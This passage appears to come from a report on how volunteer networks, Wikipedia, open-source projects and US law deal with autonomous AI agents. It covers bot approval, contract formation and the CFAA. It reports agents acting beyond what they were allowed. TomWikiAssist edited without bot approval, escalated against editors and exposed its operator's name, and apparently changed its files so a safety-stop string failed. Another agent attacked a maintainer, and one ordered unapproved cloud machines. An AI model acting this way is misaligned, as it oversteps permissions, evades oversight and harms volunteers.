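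ZMap's default settings are usually safe, so a user who never reads the advice on scanning still gets some protection. Developers could likewise make software that connects a model to a scanner refuse, by default, to probe outside addresses until a person has approved the plan and supplied a working contact. A determined operator could remove the check, but an operator who had never heard of measurement norms would at least learn that a scan was planned.

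## How do volunteer communities admit, restrict and remove agents?

Volunteer communities review applications and argue in public to decide who gets in, what newcomers may do at first and who has to leave. If that fails, they cut off the person's access. Most of these procedures are older than AI agents and assume that a newcomer is a person who wants to stay. In 2025 and 2026 several projects wrote rules for AI, and even the permissive rules require a human to take responsibility for the work.

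### Governing without courts

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed themselves, in some cases for centuries. *Governing the Commons* (1990) sets out what the lasting ones had in common. They defined clearly who could use the resource, and the users could change the rules. Users watched for breaches themselves or appointed someone to do it, and they had a cheap way to settle disputes. A first offence brought a small penalty, and repeat offenders faced heavier ones.

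A small first penalty makes sense because the offender may have misunderstood the rule. It also shows others that violations are noticed, and people are more likely to follow a rule when they believe others do.

Warnings and bans work less well on agents than they did on villagers sharing a pasture, who could not return under a new identity. A warning has no lasting effect unless the agent stores it or passes it on to its operator, and an operator who loses one account can often open another the same day.

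The licence of the Catalan network guifi.net gives anyone the right to join, learn how the network works and offer services on it. Members may use the network for any purpose as long as they do not harm its operation, other users' rights or the free flow of content, and they must extend the same terms to whoever joins next. The terms are the same whether a person or a program sends the traffic. A scan that saturated the rooftop links would violate the terms, but a slow one probably would not. For disputes between members, guifi.net offers conciliation, then mediation, then arbitration, with graduated sanctions. An agent could write letters during this process, but only its operator could agree to a settlement and pay for it.

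Freifunk, a German movement that builds free wireless networks, uses a much shorter text, the Pico Peering Agreement. Each equipment owner agrees to carry other people's traffic for free without interfering with it, to publish the details needed to connect, and to provide at least an email address for contact. Owners do not guarantee any service and may withdraw it at any time without notice. They may also set their own acceptable use policies, as long as these do not contradict the other terms.

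An owner who objects to an agent's scan is therefore clearly allowed to switch off the connection altogether, but discarding only the agent's probes as they pass through could count as interference.

### How DN42 reviews newcomers

According to DN42's guide, an applicant prepares a pull request in a personal copy of the registry. If a reviewer finds a mistake, the applicant has to correct the same request and sign the changes again with a cryptographic key, because opening a new request would lose the discussion history. The signature shows that the same keyholder made each change, but not who or what holds the key.

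Long before the May agent, DN42 told users not to create tools that regularly push automated changes to repositories unless the registry maintainers had agreed. The rule appears in a 2022 copy of the registry's guide. An agent would probably need that agreement to update its own entries every night, but not to file a single application.

DN42 members who want more than the usual allocation must demonstrate need by showing that they are fully using the addresses they hold. Expected growth does not count, and members planning a new service should run it before asking for more. A request for 256 or more IPv4 addresses, about a thousandth of the main range, needs consensus on the mailing list, and DN42 describes such requests as "almost never granted".

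A rule that requires a running service is harder to get around with fluent text than one that requires only a justification. An agent can write a persuasive plan in seconds, but a service takes longer to set up, and other members can check that it exists. The rule protects DN42 from address hoarding but does little to stop scans, because a scanner needs only one address.

DN42 also tells members not to open gateways that let people on the public internet reach its addresses directly, mainly because it wants people to learn by building their own connection. It says closed gateways also help keep out abuse, such as AI scrapers (programs that copy content in bulk, often to train AI models) and large-scale crawlers. The ban would not keep out an agent that registered and connected as a member.

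The page history does not show whether DN42 wrote this passage in response to the May agent. An early version of the policies has no section on gateways and no mention of AI. A later edit added both, but the record of that edit shows no date. At that stage DN42 only "actively discouraged" gateways, and the current wording is firmer. The footer gives 22 June 2026 as the date of the last edit, but the same date appears under old versions, so it can't be used to date any of them. The passage may have been written before May 2026 or shortly after.

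DN42 is slow to remove entries that nobody uses. Once a year, maintainers may remove a member who has neither announced routes nor edited their entries for three years. If an agent registered a network in the spring of 2026 and its operator then lost interest, the entry could stay until 2029. If a member is causing trouble now, neighbours can close their routing sessions with that member, which is also the remedy for rude scanners.

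### Wikipedia's approval process for bots

Bots, programs that edit without a person approving each change, have repaired links and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia for over two decades. The English edition requires approval for nearly all bots.

A bot's operator files a public request that describes the task, how often the bot will edit and whether anyone will supervise it. Other editors can ask questions or object. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, may then allow a short trial, often of a few dozen edits, and people inspect those edits before the panel decides. Approval covers only the task in the request.

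The policy places these duties on the operator:

- Run the bot from a separate account whose page identifies the operator's own account.
- Answer questions about its edits promptly and politely.
- Keep to tasks that editors agree are useful.
- Repair any damage if it malfunctions.

Wikipedia administrators may block a bot that runs without approval or goes beyond what was approved. The operator does not have to give a legal name, but Wikipedia asks for an account with a history, which an editor who has spent years building a reputation will not want to lose.

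AI agents do not fit this process neatly. Wikipedia also has a rule on "bot-like editing", which lets editors treat fast, careless changes the same way whether a person or a program makes them. In February 2026 editors began a public discussion about protection against agents. Some argued that this rule already covered agents, while others pointed out that an agent can edit at a human pace. The discussion had drawn more than 140 comments from over 36 people by the time The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* described it, and editors by then had a specific case to discuss.

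### The TomWikiAssist case

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and created several articles, mostly on AI safety and forecasting. One was about Long Bets, a site for wagers on the distant future. The Wikipedian judged it a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert's. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the prose as machine-written and flagged it on 6 March.

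The agent soon replied that it ran on Claude, Anthropic's language model, and on OpenClaw, the same software as the laboratory agents that Shapira and colleagues tried to break. It added a notice to its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account and that it took "responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing" of its additions. This gave editors little assurance, because Wikipedia's bot policy makes the operator responsible and the agent had nothing to lose by breaking its promise.

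Nobody had applied for bot approval. When editors asked about this, the agent said that continuing without approval was a plausible interpretation of the rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). The agent also wrote that it had chosen the topics itself and that no human had reviewed the individual edits.

One editor then posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety stop in Claude, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor blocked the account. A blocked user can normally still write on their own talk page, and a few days later the editor who had blocked the agent used that page to ask what its purpose had been. The agent answered at length the next day and gave the full name of a person it described as its operator.

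Someone posted the string again, but this time it had no effect. The agent wrote a complaint against the editor who had used it. It objected that the editor had called it a "clanker", an insult for robots, and argued that the string was harassment because it interfered with a contributor's participation in a discussion. It also described requests for its operator's identity as an attack on a private individual, although it had published the name itself. The block kept it from filing a formal complaint, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing one. Wikipedia then also withdrew the agent's access to the talk page.

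The agent continued its protest on a blog. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the post, in which the agent wrote, "The talk page is silent now. I can't reply." The agent accepted the block as fair but objected to the editors' questions about whether it had really chosen its own topics. It did not mention the conduct complaint. It also wrote about the dispute on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, where another agent offered sympathetic advice.

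The editors applied graduated sanctions in a fairly standard way. They flagged an article, asked questions and blocked the account. They revoked its access to its talk page only after the agent had used that page to pursue a quarrel. The string was the exception, because it is not on any list of penalties and one editor used it before anyone had blocked the account.

### Which rules the agent broke

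Press reports in late March presented the case alongside Wikipedia's new ban on machine-written article text, so it is easy to assume that the agent fell foul of that ban. The dates rule this out:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-February | Editors begin a public discussion about AI agents |
| First week of March | TomWikiAssist starts editing |
| 6 March | Volunteers flag an article; the agent discloses what it is; the block follows |
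| 12 March | The agent publishes a blog post that mentions losing its talk page |
| 19 March | Editors report a second suspected agent |
| 20 March | The stricter rule on machine-written text takes effect |

The date of the blog post comes from IBTimes UK. If that date is right, the agent had lost even its talk page at least eight days before the new rule. IBTimes UK also mentions "weeks of productive editing" before the block, which cannot be right because the account started in March and was flagged by March 6.

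Editors could rely on two older rules, both of which the agent had broken. IBTimes UK attributes the block to the agent's lack of bot approval, while The Wikipedian puts more weight on a guideline against using AI to generate new articles from scratch.

The older guideline covered only new articles, but TomWikiAssist had also edited existing pages. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that the replacement prohibits text generated by language models in both new and existing articles. Editors may still ask a model for suggestions on their own writing, if they review the result and the model adds no content of its own. The proposal passed by 40 votes to 2, according to IBTimes UK. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed it, told Adair that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and disrupt the site on a larger scale than even a human editor using AI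 could.

The new rule covers text and does not ban agents themselves. An agent that only repaired dead links would add no prose, so the rule would not apply, but the agent would still need bot approval.

### The operator's silence and the published name

The operator made no public reply that editors could respond to. The Wikipedian wrote to a person believed to be the operator but had received no answer when it published its account. The only sign of a response is in the agent's public code on GitHub, where the editor whom the agent had accused found evidence of a change between the first and second uses of the string. Such a change would explain why the string stopped working. The Wikipedian attributes the change to the operator, which is plausible, but agents built on OpenClaw can rewrite their own files, so the agent could have made the change itself.

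The editors had to decide whether they could discuss the name the agent had given for its operator. Wikipedia forbids "outing", which means publishing another editor's real identity when that editor has not disclosed it on the site. If the agent's words count as the operator's, the operator disclosed the name voluntarily and editors could discuss it. If they do not, the account outed someone, and the editors would have to remove the name, which was their only lead to the operator. The name might also have been wrong, because a language model can invent a name or pick up an unrelated person's name from its files.

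Removing the name and contacting the person privately seems the better course. Wikipedia does not need a legal name to block an account, and a false one could seriously harm an innocent person. IBTimes UK later printed a name and an employer as fact, without explaining how it had confirmed them.

Bot approval would have avoided the problem, because the operator would have linked the agent to an existing Wikipedia account and editors could have questioned a person with a pseudonym.

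Some editors doubted that TomWikiAssist was an agent. One replied that this made no difference, since a human pretending to be an agent would need the same treatment. This is correct for the block, because everyone could see the article and the lack of approval. Whether TomWikiAssist was an agent matters more for the outing question, because a human who typed the name would have known whether it was their own.

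The second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, made machine-written edits to a range of articles and ignored warnings. It also used residential proxies, which route traffic through household connections, making its source harder to recognise. Editors blocked it too, but they had no operator's page to consult and got no answers to their questions.

### What free-software projects decided

Free-software projects face a similar problem with pull requests, and they have come to different conclusions about machine-written code. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned AI-generated contributions as early as 2024. Later policies range from refusal to acceptance with conditions:

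| Project | Date | Machine-written code | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEMU, which imitates one computer on another | June 2025 | Refuses it | Certify the right to submit the code |
| Fedora, a version of Linux | October 2025 | Accepts it; requires disclosure if much of it is unaltered | Answer for the entire contribution |
| The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system | By early 2026 | Accepts it, with a tag that names the tool | Review it and sign off personally |
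| LLVM, a set of tools for building programs | January 2026 | Accepts it after human review | Understand it and answer reviewers' questions |

QEMU bans model-generated code because of copyright concerns. Contributors have to certify that they have the right to submit their code, and QEMU's maintainers doubted that anyone could certify this for the output of a model trained on other people's programs. The ban therefore applies regardless of a patch's quality and would not end just because models became better at programming.

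The Linux kernel accepts contributions made with the help of AI agents, but its rules forbid an agent to add the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a contributor certifies the origin of the code. A person has to add the line and take responsibility for the contribution.

Of the four, LLVM's policy deals most directly with agents. It bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval, for example by posting review comments on their own. It also forbids using AI on tasks set aside for beginners, because those tasks exist to teach newcomers how to contribute.

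None of the three permissive projects accepts an agent as a contributor in its own right. Reviewers can learn from a required disclosure how the code was made, but they need a sign-off to know whom to ask about it. The sign-off matters more for an unattended agent, because a maintainer who needs somebody to fix a fault next month can't find that person from a "written by AI" label.

Smaller communities often settle the matter with one message. On 1 May 2026, a member of a mailing list on internet history posted a ChatGPT summary of a 48-message thread. Touch, the list's owner, asked people not to post generated content because the list was for people, not machines, and added that such tools "can create their own list" (*A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, 2026). A polite request was a sensible first step because the poster was a regular human participant.

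### Should communities let agents in?

Much of the case for excluding agents is that reviewing their output takes up volunteers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, reported in July 2025 that about a fifth of the year's security reports were worthless AI output. Only about 5 per cent of all the reports had described real vulnerabilities. Volunteers had to read every report, and curl stopped paying rewards for them at the end of January 2026. People submitted most of the AI-generated reports themselves, but an unattended agent could submit many more.

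Better models will reduce the number of bad submissions, but somebody still has to review the good ones. Reviewers put up with poor first attempts partly because a beginner may become a colleague, but the time they spend teaching an agent is mostly lost if it retains nothing after its session ends.

An agent also has no reputation of its own to protect, whereas a human contributor who wastes people's time risks losing standing among colleagues. An agent can respond to rejection by escalating, as in February 2026, when one published an article attacking a volunteer at matplotlib, a charting library, who had rejected its code.

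Agents and AI tools can also do work that volunteers want done. In the autumn of 2025, curl fixed dozens of bugs from a list that a researcher, Joshua Rogers, had compiled with AI tools. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, praised the list only months after complaining about worthless AI-generated reports. Under a blanket ban on AI-assisted reports, curl would have missed those fixes.

Bans can also reward concealment. If agents are blocked when they disclose what they are but not when they keep quiet, operators will learn to tell them to keep quiet. DN42 is a better example of this than TomWikiAssist, whose writing volunteers had already flagged when it disclosed what it was. On DN42, the agent that applied correctly in the spring attracted little attention, while the one that introduced itself as an AI drew suspicion from the first morning, although much of the suspicion came from its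 talk of an index.

A ban is useful even when people evade it, because it lets a maintainer close a request in one line without debating its merits. This saves the time the ban was meant to protect. The maintainers who argued with the May agent about bandwidth had no such rule to cite.

Admitting agents under a human's name seems the better default for communities that can do some review. The operator would apply from an established account, describe one task and accept a small limit, such as one open request at a time. Wikipedia's trial period is a good model, but it depends on the bot continuing to behave as it did during the trial. An agent may behave differently after its developer updates the model or after it rewrites its own instructions. Approval should lapse when the model or the task changes, and the operator should have to report the change, since the community may have no other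 way to notice it.

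## Do terms of service bind the person whose agent accepts or ignores them?

If an agent ticks a box to accept a website's terms, those terms probably bind its operator. Terms that are only linked at the foot of a page often bind nobody, whether the visitor is a person or an agent. Most courtesy rules on volunteer networks are probably not contracts, and a volunteer who proved a breach would seldom recover much money.

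### How a contract forms online

A contract needs agreement: one side offers terms and the other accepts them. On a website, courts look for notice of the terms and for some act that counts as accepting them. Atkinson (2025), in *Putting GenAI on Notice*, describes three common arrangements:

| Type | What the visitor does | Do courts enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clickwrap | Ticks a box or presses "I agree" | Usually |
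| Sign-in wrap | Signs up or logs in, next to a notice that this means accepting the terms | Depends on how clear the notice is |
| Browsewrap | Carries on using the site, which links to its terms | Reluctantly, and only with proof of notice |

A visitor has actual notice after receiving the terms, for instance by opening the page they are on. Inquiry notice is weaker and means that a reasonably careful visitor would have seen enough to look for the terms. Either kind of notice can be enough for browsewrap terms, by far the most common type.

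NCLC's *Challenging Electronic Assent* explains that the side that wants to enforce the terms has to prove the agreement. A volunteer service therefore needs a record of which account accepted which version of its terms. Without one, it may fail to enforce the terms even if the agent ticked the box.

### Contracts made by software

In ordinary law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person and can commit that person to a contract. A program cannot agree to anything, so Atkinson treats a bot as a tool and holds whoever deploys it responsible for what it does. In American statutes, the term "electronic agent" also refers to a tool.

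Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, a program can form a contract with a person or with another program. Two programs can do so "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", according to the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*.

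The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 stops courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act leaves other law to decide when an action is attributable. The drafters of the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treated a program's actions as those of the person using it, but they were thinking of programs that follow preset instructions. They expected courts to adapt if programs learned to devise their own instructions.

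UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, covered such programs in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can copy into their own law. Under its text and guide (UNCITRAL 2025), an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result alone does not change this, and the person need not know about each step. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For a hobbyist's agent, all three point to the operator. The Model Law does not cover whether the operator then owes anything, which depends on other rules.

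Some lawyers think this stretches the idea of agreement too far. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intention to support a contractual promise. The instruction "Create an index of the network" is vague. But the objection is weaker for routine steps, such as opening an account, than for an unusual promise that the operator never considered.

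Under these rules, the May agent's operator probably owed AWS for the cloud machines the agent ordered, even for machines the operator had never heard of. The agent ordered them through AWS's automated system with a key the operator had supplied, and AWS had no obvious reason to think the order would surprise the operator.

It is less clear whether the American statutes cover a hobby network. Under the U.S. Code, E-SIGN applies to transactions in "business, consumer, or commercial affairs", and an application for free private addresses may be none of these. Ordinary contract law would then apply, but courts have been applying it to machines for decades. In a 1971 English case about a car park's ticket machine, the judge Lord Denning reasoned that a customer accepts such a machine's offer by putting money in the slot. A Canadian court held in 2011 that people who index a website cannot avoid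 liability by automating the work.

### An agent that ticks "I agree"

Suppose Iris, the invented student from DN42, asks her agent to map every drinking fountain in her region. The agent finds a volunteer-run map service she has never seen, opens an account and ticks "I agree". The terms allow 1,000 requests a day, and the agent makes 40,000 overnight.

The terms probably bind Iris, because opening an account was an ordinary step towards the goal she set. She has not read them, but people who tick such boxes themselves rarely read the terms either, and they are normally still bound. Even if she had privately told the agent never to accept any terms, she would probably be bound, because the service could not have known about that instruction.

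She would have a better defence against a bizarre term, such as a charge of €500 for every extra request, because courts can refuse to enforce unfair terms no matter who accepted them.

The service might still struggle to prove its case. It has a username and an email address, both of which the agent may have created. The best evidence that Iris's agent accepted the terms is probably in the agent's own log, which Iris controls.

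### An agent that never meets the terms

Now suppose the map service requires no account and only links to its terms at the foot of each page. If the agent never follows the link, Iris is in much the same position as a person who did not notice it. The terms probably do not bind her unless the link was prominent.

Courts developed the test of whether a link to the terms is "prominent" for people looking at screens, and it is hard to say what the word means for an agent. An agent that reads a page's code may find a link in tiny grey print as easily as a large one, while an agent that uses a programming interface may never encounter a link at all.

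Atkinson proposes a stricter approach for bots. If a bot copies the page containing the terms, the person who deployed it has actual notice, because terms can bind people who do not understand them. Programming the bot to skip that page would not help, since avoiding the terms requires knowing they exist. This is a proposal, not settled law, and it is open to the objection that a file in a scraper's storage has not informed anyone. The objection is weaker for an AI agent, which can work out what the terms require and may have logged that it was about to break them.

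Volunteers can avoid much of this uncertainty by telling the agent their terms. In *Register.com v. Verio*, a 2004 case about automated queries to a register of domain names, an American appeals court held that someone who knowingly takes a benefit offered on stated conditions accepts those conditions, even without clicking to agree. Where the 1999 Act applies, a message generally counts as received once it reaches a system that the recipient uses for such messages, even if nobody knows it is there. An operator who lets an agent handle the correspondence would therefore have trouble claiming not to have known the terms.

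DN42's volunteers gave the May agent notice by telling it to read the registration guide. But the agent never received the benefit, because nobody admitted it to the network.

### Who may open an account?

Many services forbid automated sign-up but allow a program to use an account that a person has opened. GitHub's *Terms of Service*, in force since 27 April 2026, state, for example, that "You must be a human to create an Account." They allow a machine account, which exists only to perform automated tasks, if a human sets it up, accepts the terms and supplies a valid email address. Several people may direct the machine, but the account's owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions".

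If an agent registers itself anyway, its operator might argue that there is no contract, because GitHub offers accounts only to humans. That argument probably fails if the agent is a tool, because the operator is then a human who accepted the terms by signing up and broke one of them by using a forbidden method. Similarly, under UNCITRAL's Model Law, using an automated system does not by itself excuse a failure to follow a legal rule. GitHub could close the account whether or not there is a contract.

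The owner of a machine account is answerable to GitHub but not necessarily to the volunteers whose projects are on the site. A maintainer insulted by an agent can report the account but probably cannot sue its owner for breaking GitHub's terms. The owner may also be hard to identify, because GitHub does not require a real name for a free personal account.

Projects can set their own terms on top of GitHub's. A useful rule would make whoever opened an account responsible for everything it posts. A checkbox in the form for proposing changes would make acceptance much easier to prove than a sentence in a contributor guide. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court noted that Amazon could still use private terms to regulate its users' access.

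### Does robots.txt have legal force?

Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the pages crawlers should leave alone, in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as a proposed standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. A crawler looks for the rules under its own name or, if there are none, the rules for all crawlers. If the file doesn't exist, the crawler may fetch any page. If a server error makes the file unreachable, the crawler must assume the whole site is off limits.

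Koster, Illyes and colleagues write in *Robots Exclusion Protocol* that crawlers are only "requested to honor" the rules in a site's robots.txt file, which "are not a form of access authorization". Owners who want to keep a page private should protect it with something like a password, since listing it in the file makes its location public. The file also does not apply to port scans, so it would not have helped DN42.

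In December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI broke copyright law when its crawler ignored the publisher's robots.txt files. The law prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to a work, and the court compared the files to a "keep off the grass" sign. Three days later, the judge refused to let Ziff Davis amend the claim. Stein (2025) reasoned in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* that a robots.txt file has no effect unless a bot's maker chooses to obey it, and that this is true even if reputable companies normally do.

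That decision concerns one copyright provision, and ignoring robots.txt might still breach a contract or be a tort. Goldman, in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding*, found only 17 results in a large legal database for "robots.txt" or "robot exclusion", and considers the wider question open. The position was much the same in May 2026, when Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* described the file as historically voluntary and attributed the argument for contract and tort liability to recent scholarship.

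Chang and He (2025) argue in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* that a robots.txt file can form a contract between a site's owner and whoever deploys a crawler. The site's owner offers access on certain conditions, and the deployer accepts by fetching the pages. Each side gets something of value, such as visibility for the site and information for the crawler's owner. They also say that the site's owner wrote the file deliberately, which suggests an intention to create legal obligations.

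The last step is doubtful, because the standard describes the rules as requests. Chang and He accept an awkward consequence of their argument, which is that a file banning all crawlers creates no contract because it offers crawlers nothing. A volunteer who bans every crawler would therefore have a weaker contract claim than one who admits some on conditions.

Site operators are safer if their terms of service require compliance with robots.txt. LinkedIn's did, and Chang and He report that a court found the scraping company hiQ in breach of contract. In a dispute between the search companies Baidu and Qihoo, a Chinese court held that Baidu's robots.txt file was not a contract, but that Qihoo had violated commercial ethics by ignoring a convention it used itself. That reasoning applies more readily to business rivals than to a hobbyist with an agent.

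Not having a robots.txt file can also have consequences. In *Field v. Google* (2006), an American court treated a site owner's failure to opt out as permission to copy, but a Belgian court rejected a similar argument from Google. Atkinson objects to treating silence as consent because many site owners have never heard of robots.txt. Volunteers who do know about it should probably write one, which takes about five minutes.

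### Are courtesy rules contracts?

Chang and He list four requirements for a contract: an offer, acceptance, something of value and an intention to create legal obligations. The same requirements apply to the rules of volunteer networks. DN42's scanning rules probably don't meet the last one, because people who call their rules "politeness" are unlikely to have wanted a court to enforce them. English courts presume that commercial agreements are meant to be legally binding and that agreements within a family usually are not, and the rules of a hobby network seem closer to an agreement within a family.

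A peering arrangement is more like a contract because each side carries the other's traffic. But Freifunk's Pico Peering Agreement leaves little to enforce, since it lets owners withdraw at any time and guarantees no service. guifi.net's licence, which provides for arbitration, has a better chance of being enforced.

If two members do have a contract, courts may read established customs into it. A peering agreement that never mentions scans could then require the members to announce them beforehand. The complaining member would have to prove that people on the network follow the custom. This would not have helped against the May agent, which had no peering agreement with anyone.

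Even a valid peering agreement normally gives rights only to the two members who made it. If one of them floods a third member's router, the third member usually cannot sue for breach. The network cannot sue either if it has no legal existence. One solution is for a registered association, perhaps the one that owns the registry's server, to be the other party to every newcomer's agreement. It could then enforce the rules if it were willing to, but it would have to show a loss of its own to recover much.

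### What could a volunteer recover?

Damages for breach of contract normally cover the loss the breach caused. A volunteer with receipts and evidence that the agent was responsible could claim for a ruined router, a bill for extra traffic or the cost of a technician.

The losses are often small. An agent that probes all 65,535 ports on a machine every hour sends it about 1.9 gigabytes a month at the minimum probe size. A member with ten such machines on a metered connection at €2 per gigabyte would pay about €38 a month for that traffic, less than most lawyers charge for an hour. Unpaid hours are harder to claim for because the volunteer has lost time but no income, though a court might award a token sum.

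Claiming a share of the other side's profits is difficult too. Ziff Davis also argued that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself, but the court dismissed that claim because it duplicated rights under federal copyright law, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). Contract claims can fail for the same reason. In X Corp.'s case against the scraping company Bright Data, a California court held that copyright law displaced X's contract and tort claims over scraping, according to Davis Polk's *Recent District Court decision casts doubt on terms of use*. Anthropic raised the same defence when Reddit sued it, ZwillGen reports. An American community would therefore do better to complain about an agent overloading its server or registering false accounts than about it copying pages.

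An operator who has to pay will probably bear the cost alone. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) warns businesses that suppliers' contracts usually leave the customer with the risk of what an agent does. A hobbyist has even less power than a business to negotiate those terms.

### When an agent makes a promise

Suppose DN42's maintainers offer to admit Iris's agent if it scans no more than once a week and stays below 10 megabits per second. The agent agrees, and the maintainers accept its pull request. If the arrangement is a contract, the promise probably binds Iris. She sent the agent to join a network, so she could expect it to agree to conditions, and the maintainers gave her access in return. If it is not a contract, the maintainers can still remove her network if the agent exceeds the limits.

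Under common law, a promise is generally not enforceable if the recipient gave nothing in exchange, even when a human makes it. TomWikiAssist told Wikipedia's editors that it took responsibility for checking its additions, but the editors had given nothing in exchange for that promise.

Some promises should surprise everyone. DN42's members amused themselves by misleading the May agent, and one of them might have coaxed it into offering each member €1,000 for any disruption. UNCITRAL's Model Law has an optional article for this situation. The other party may not rely on an automated action if the operator could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the operator did not expect it. Both conditions have to hold:

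| The agent's promise | Could Iris have expected it? | Should the members know it would surprise her? | May they rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To scan once a week | Yes | No | Yes |
| To pay each member €1,000 for any disruption | No | Yes | No |
| To keep a public opt-out page for a year | Perhaps not | Probably not | Probably |

In a country without this article, the ordinary law of mistake would apply, and might well lead to the same results.

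An agent's statements about its own limits are relevant to whether it can bind its operator. The May agent told the volunteers that it could not write code in repositories without its user's explicit permission. If it had then promised to maintain a piece of DN42's software, they would have had reason to doubt that it could commit its operator.

The 1999 American Act also lets a person who makes a mistake when dealing with an agent, such as mistyping a figure, cancel the result if the agent gave them no chance to correct it. The person must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from it. Operators cannot use this rule to cancel the results of their agents' errors.

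Communities can settle most of these questions in advance, because the Model Law allows the parties to agree on how to attribute an agent's actions. A sensible rule would treat every message from an account as the account holder's own, and require the operator to use an account the agent does not control to confirm any important promise. In May, the operator's promise of a slower scan reached DN42 under the agent's username, so the volunteers could not be sure who had made it.

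## When does an agent's access become a computer offence in the United States?

An agent's breach of a website's terms is usually not a computer offence in the United States. The main federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who enter computers without permission or damage them. The leading decision on AI agents, from August 2026, treats the agent as a tool and its user as the person who enters the computer. For most agents on community-run infrastructure, the user is the operator. But a court would also need proof that the operator meant to enter, and operators often do not know what their agents are doing.

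### What the Act prohibits

Four of the Act's offences could apply to what an agent does. A prosecutor has to prove different things for each:

| Offence | Access | State of mind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Without authorisation, or beyond it | Intends the access | Gets information |
| Damage by transmission | Not required | Knowingly sends a program, data or a command, and intends the damage | Damage |
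| Reckless damage | Without authorisation | Intends the access, and is reckless about damage | Damage |
| Damage through access | Without authorisation | Intends the access | Damage and loss |

Access means entering a computer or a part of it, such as a folder or a database. The Act does not define authorisation. A person can lack it altogether, or exceed it by using a valid login to take information from an area that is off limits.

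The computer must be "protected". SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that Congress extended the Act in 1996 to computers used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication. That covers practically any machine on the internet. DN42's routers probably count because they reach one another through the ordinary internet. A router abroad counts if its use affects American commerce or communication.

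Damage means impairing data, a program or a system, or making it unavailable. Loss means the victim's reasonable costs, such as investigating the incident, restoring data and covering an interruption of service.

Victims can also sue under the Act. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* says that a plaintiff suing over obtained information must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. A plaintiff can sue without meeting the $5,000 threshold in a few situations, such as when someone was injured, but these will rarely apply to a hobby network. A prosecutor does not need to prove any loss for the basic offence of obtaining information, which carries up to a year in prison.

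Volunteers would struggle to show $5,000 in losses. A company that pays its technicians $50 an hour reaches that amount after 100 hours of investigation, but it is doubtful whether unpaid hours count as a cost. Small losses are also hard to combine, because only the government may count losses from related conduct that affected other computers. If a scan cost 500 DN42 members $10 each, on 500 different routers, a member who sued would probably not reach $5,000.

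The Act also rules out civil claims for negligent software design, so a volunteer cannot use it to sue a developer merely for designing an agent carelessly.

### The main cases before AI agents

*United States v. Morris* (1991) concerned a program that did more than its author wanted. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm to show how weak network security was. The worm copied itself from one machine to the next by exploiting faults in common programs and guessing passwords. Morris had tried to stop it from installing itself repeatedly on the same machine, but he misjudged how fast it would copy itself, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

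Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage. A federal appeals court disagreed, holding that the Act as it then stood required proof only that he intended the unauthorised access. The fourth offence in the table still requires only that intent. Morris was sentenced to probation, community service and a fine of $10,050.

In *Moulton v. VC3* (2000), the port-scanning case from Georgia, Scott Moulton was responsible for part of the network he scanned. He maintained computers for a county's emergency call centre and was worried about the security of a connection to it. His scan of the county's network included a server belonging to VC3, another county contractor. He stopped when VC3 complained, but the police still arrested him. In the civil case that followed, the court held that the scan had not broken the Act, because it had not given him access to VC3's network or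 interrupted service, and the time VC3 spent investigating was not damage.

That last point is weaker today because in 2001 Congress added a definition of loss that includes the cost of responding to an offence. But a victim still has to show that there was an offence, so the finding that Moulton's scan did not give him access remains useful to anyone who scans, although other courts do not have to follow it.

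*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) dealt with access after a refusal. Power ran a website that combined users' contacts from several social networks. With its users' permission, it used their Facebook accounts to send their friends a promotion. Facebook told Power by letter to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched addresses and continued.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Power's access was unauthorised once it had received Facebook's cease-and-desist letter, because it then needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and carries a shotgun into the bank. The bank may throw him out even though the friend gave him permission to open the box.

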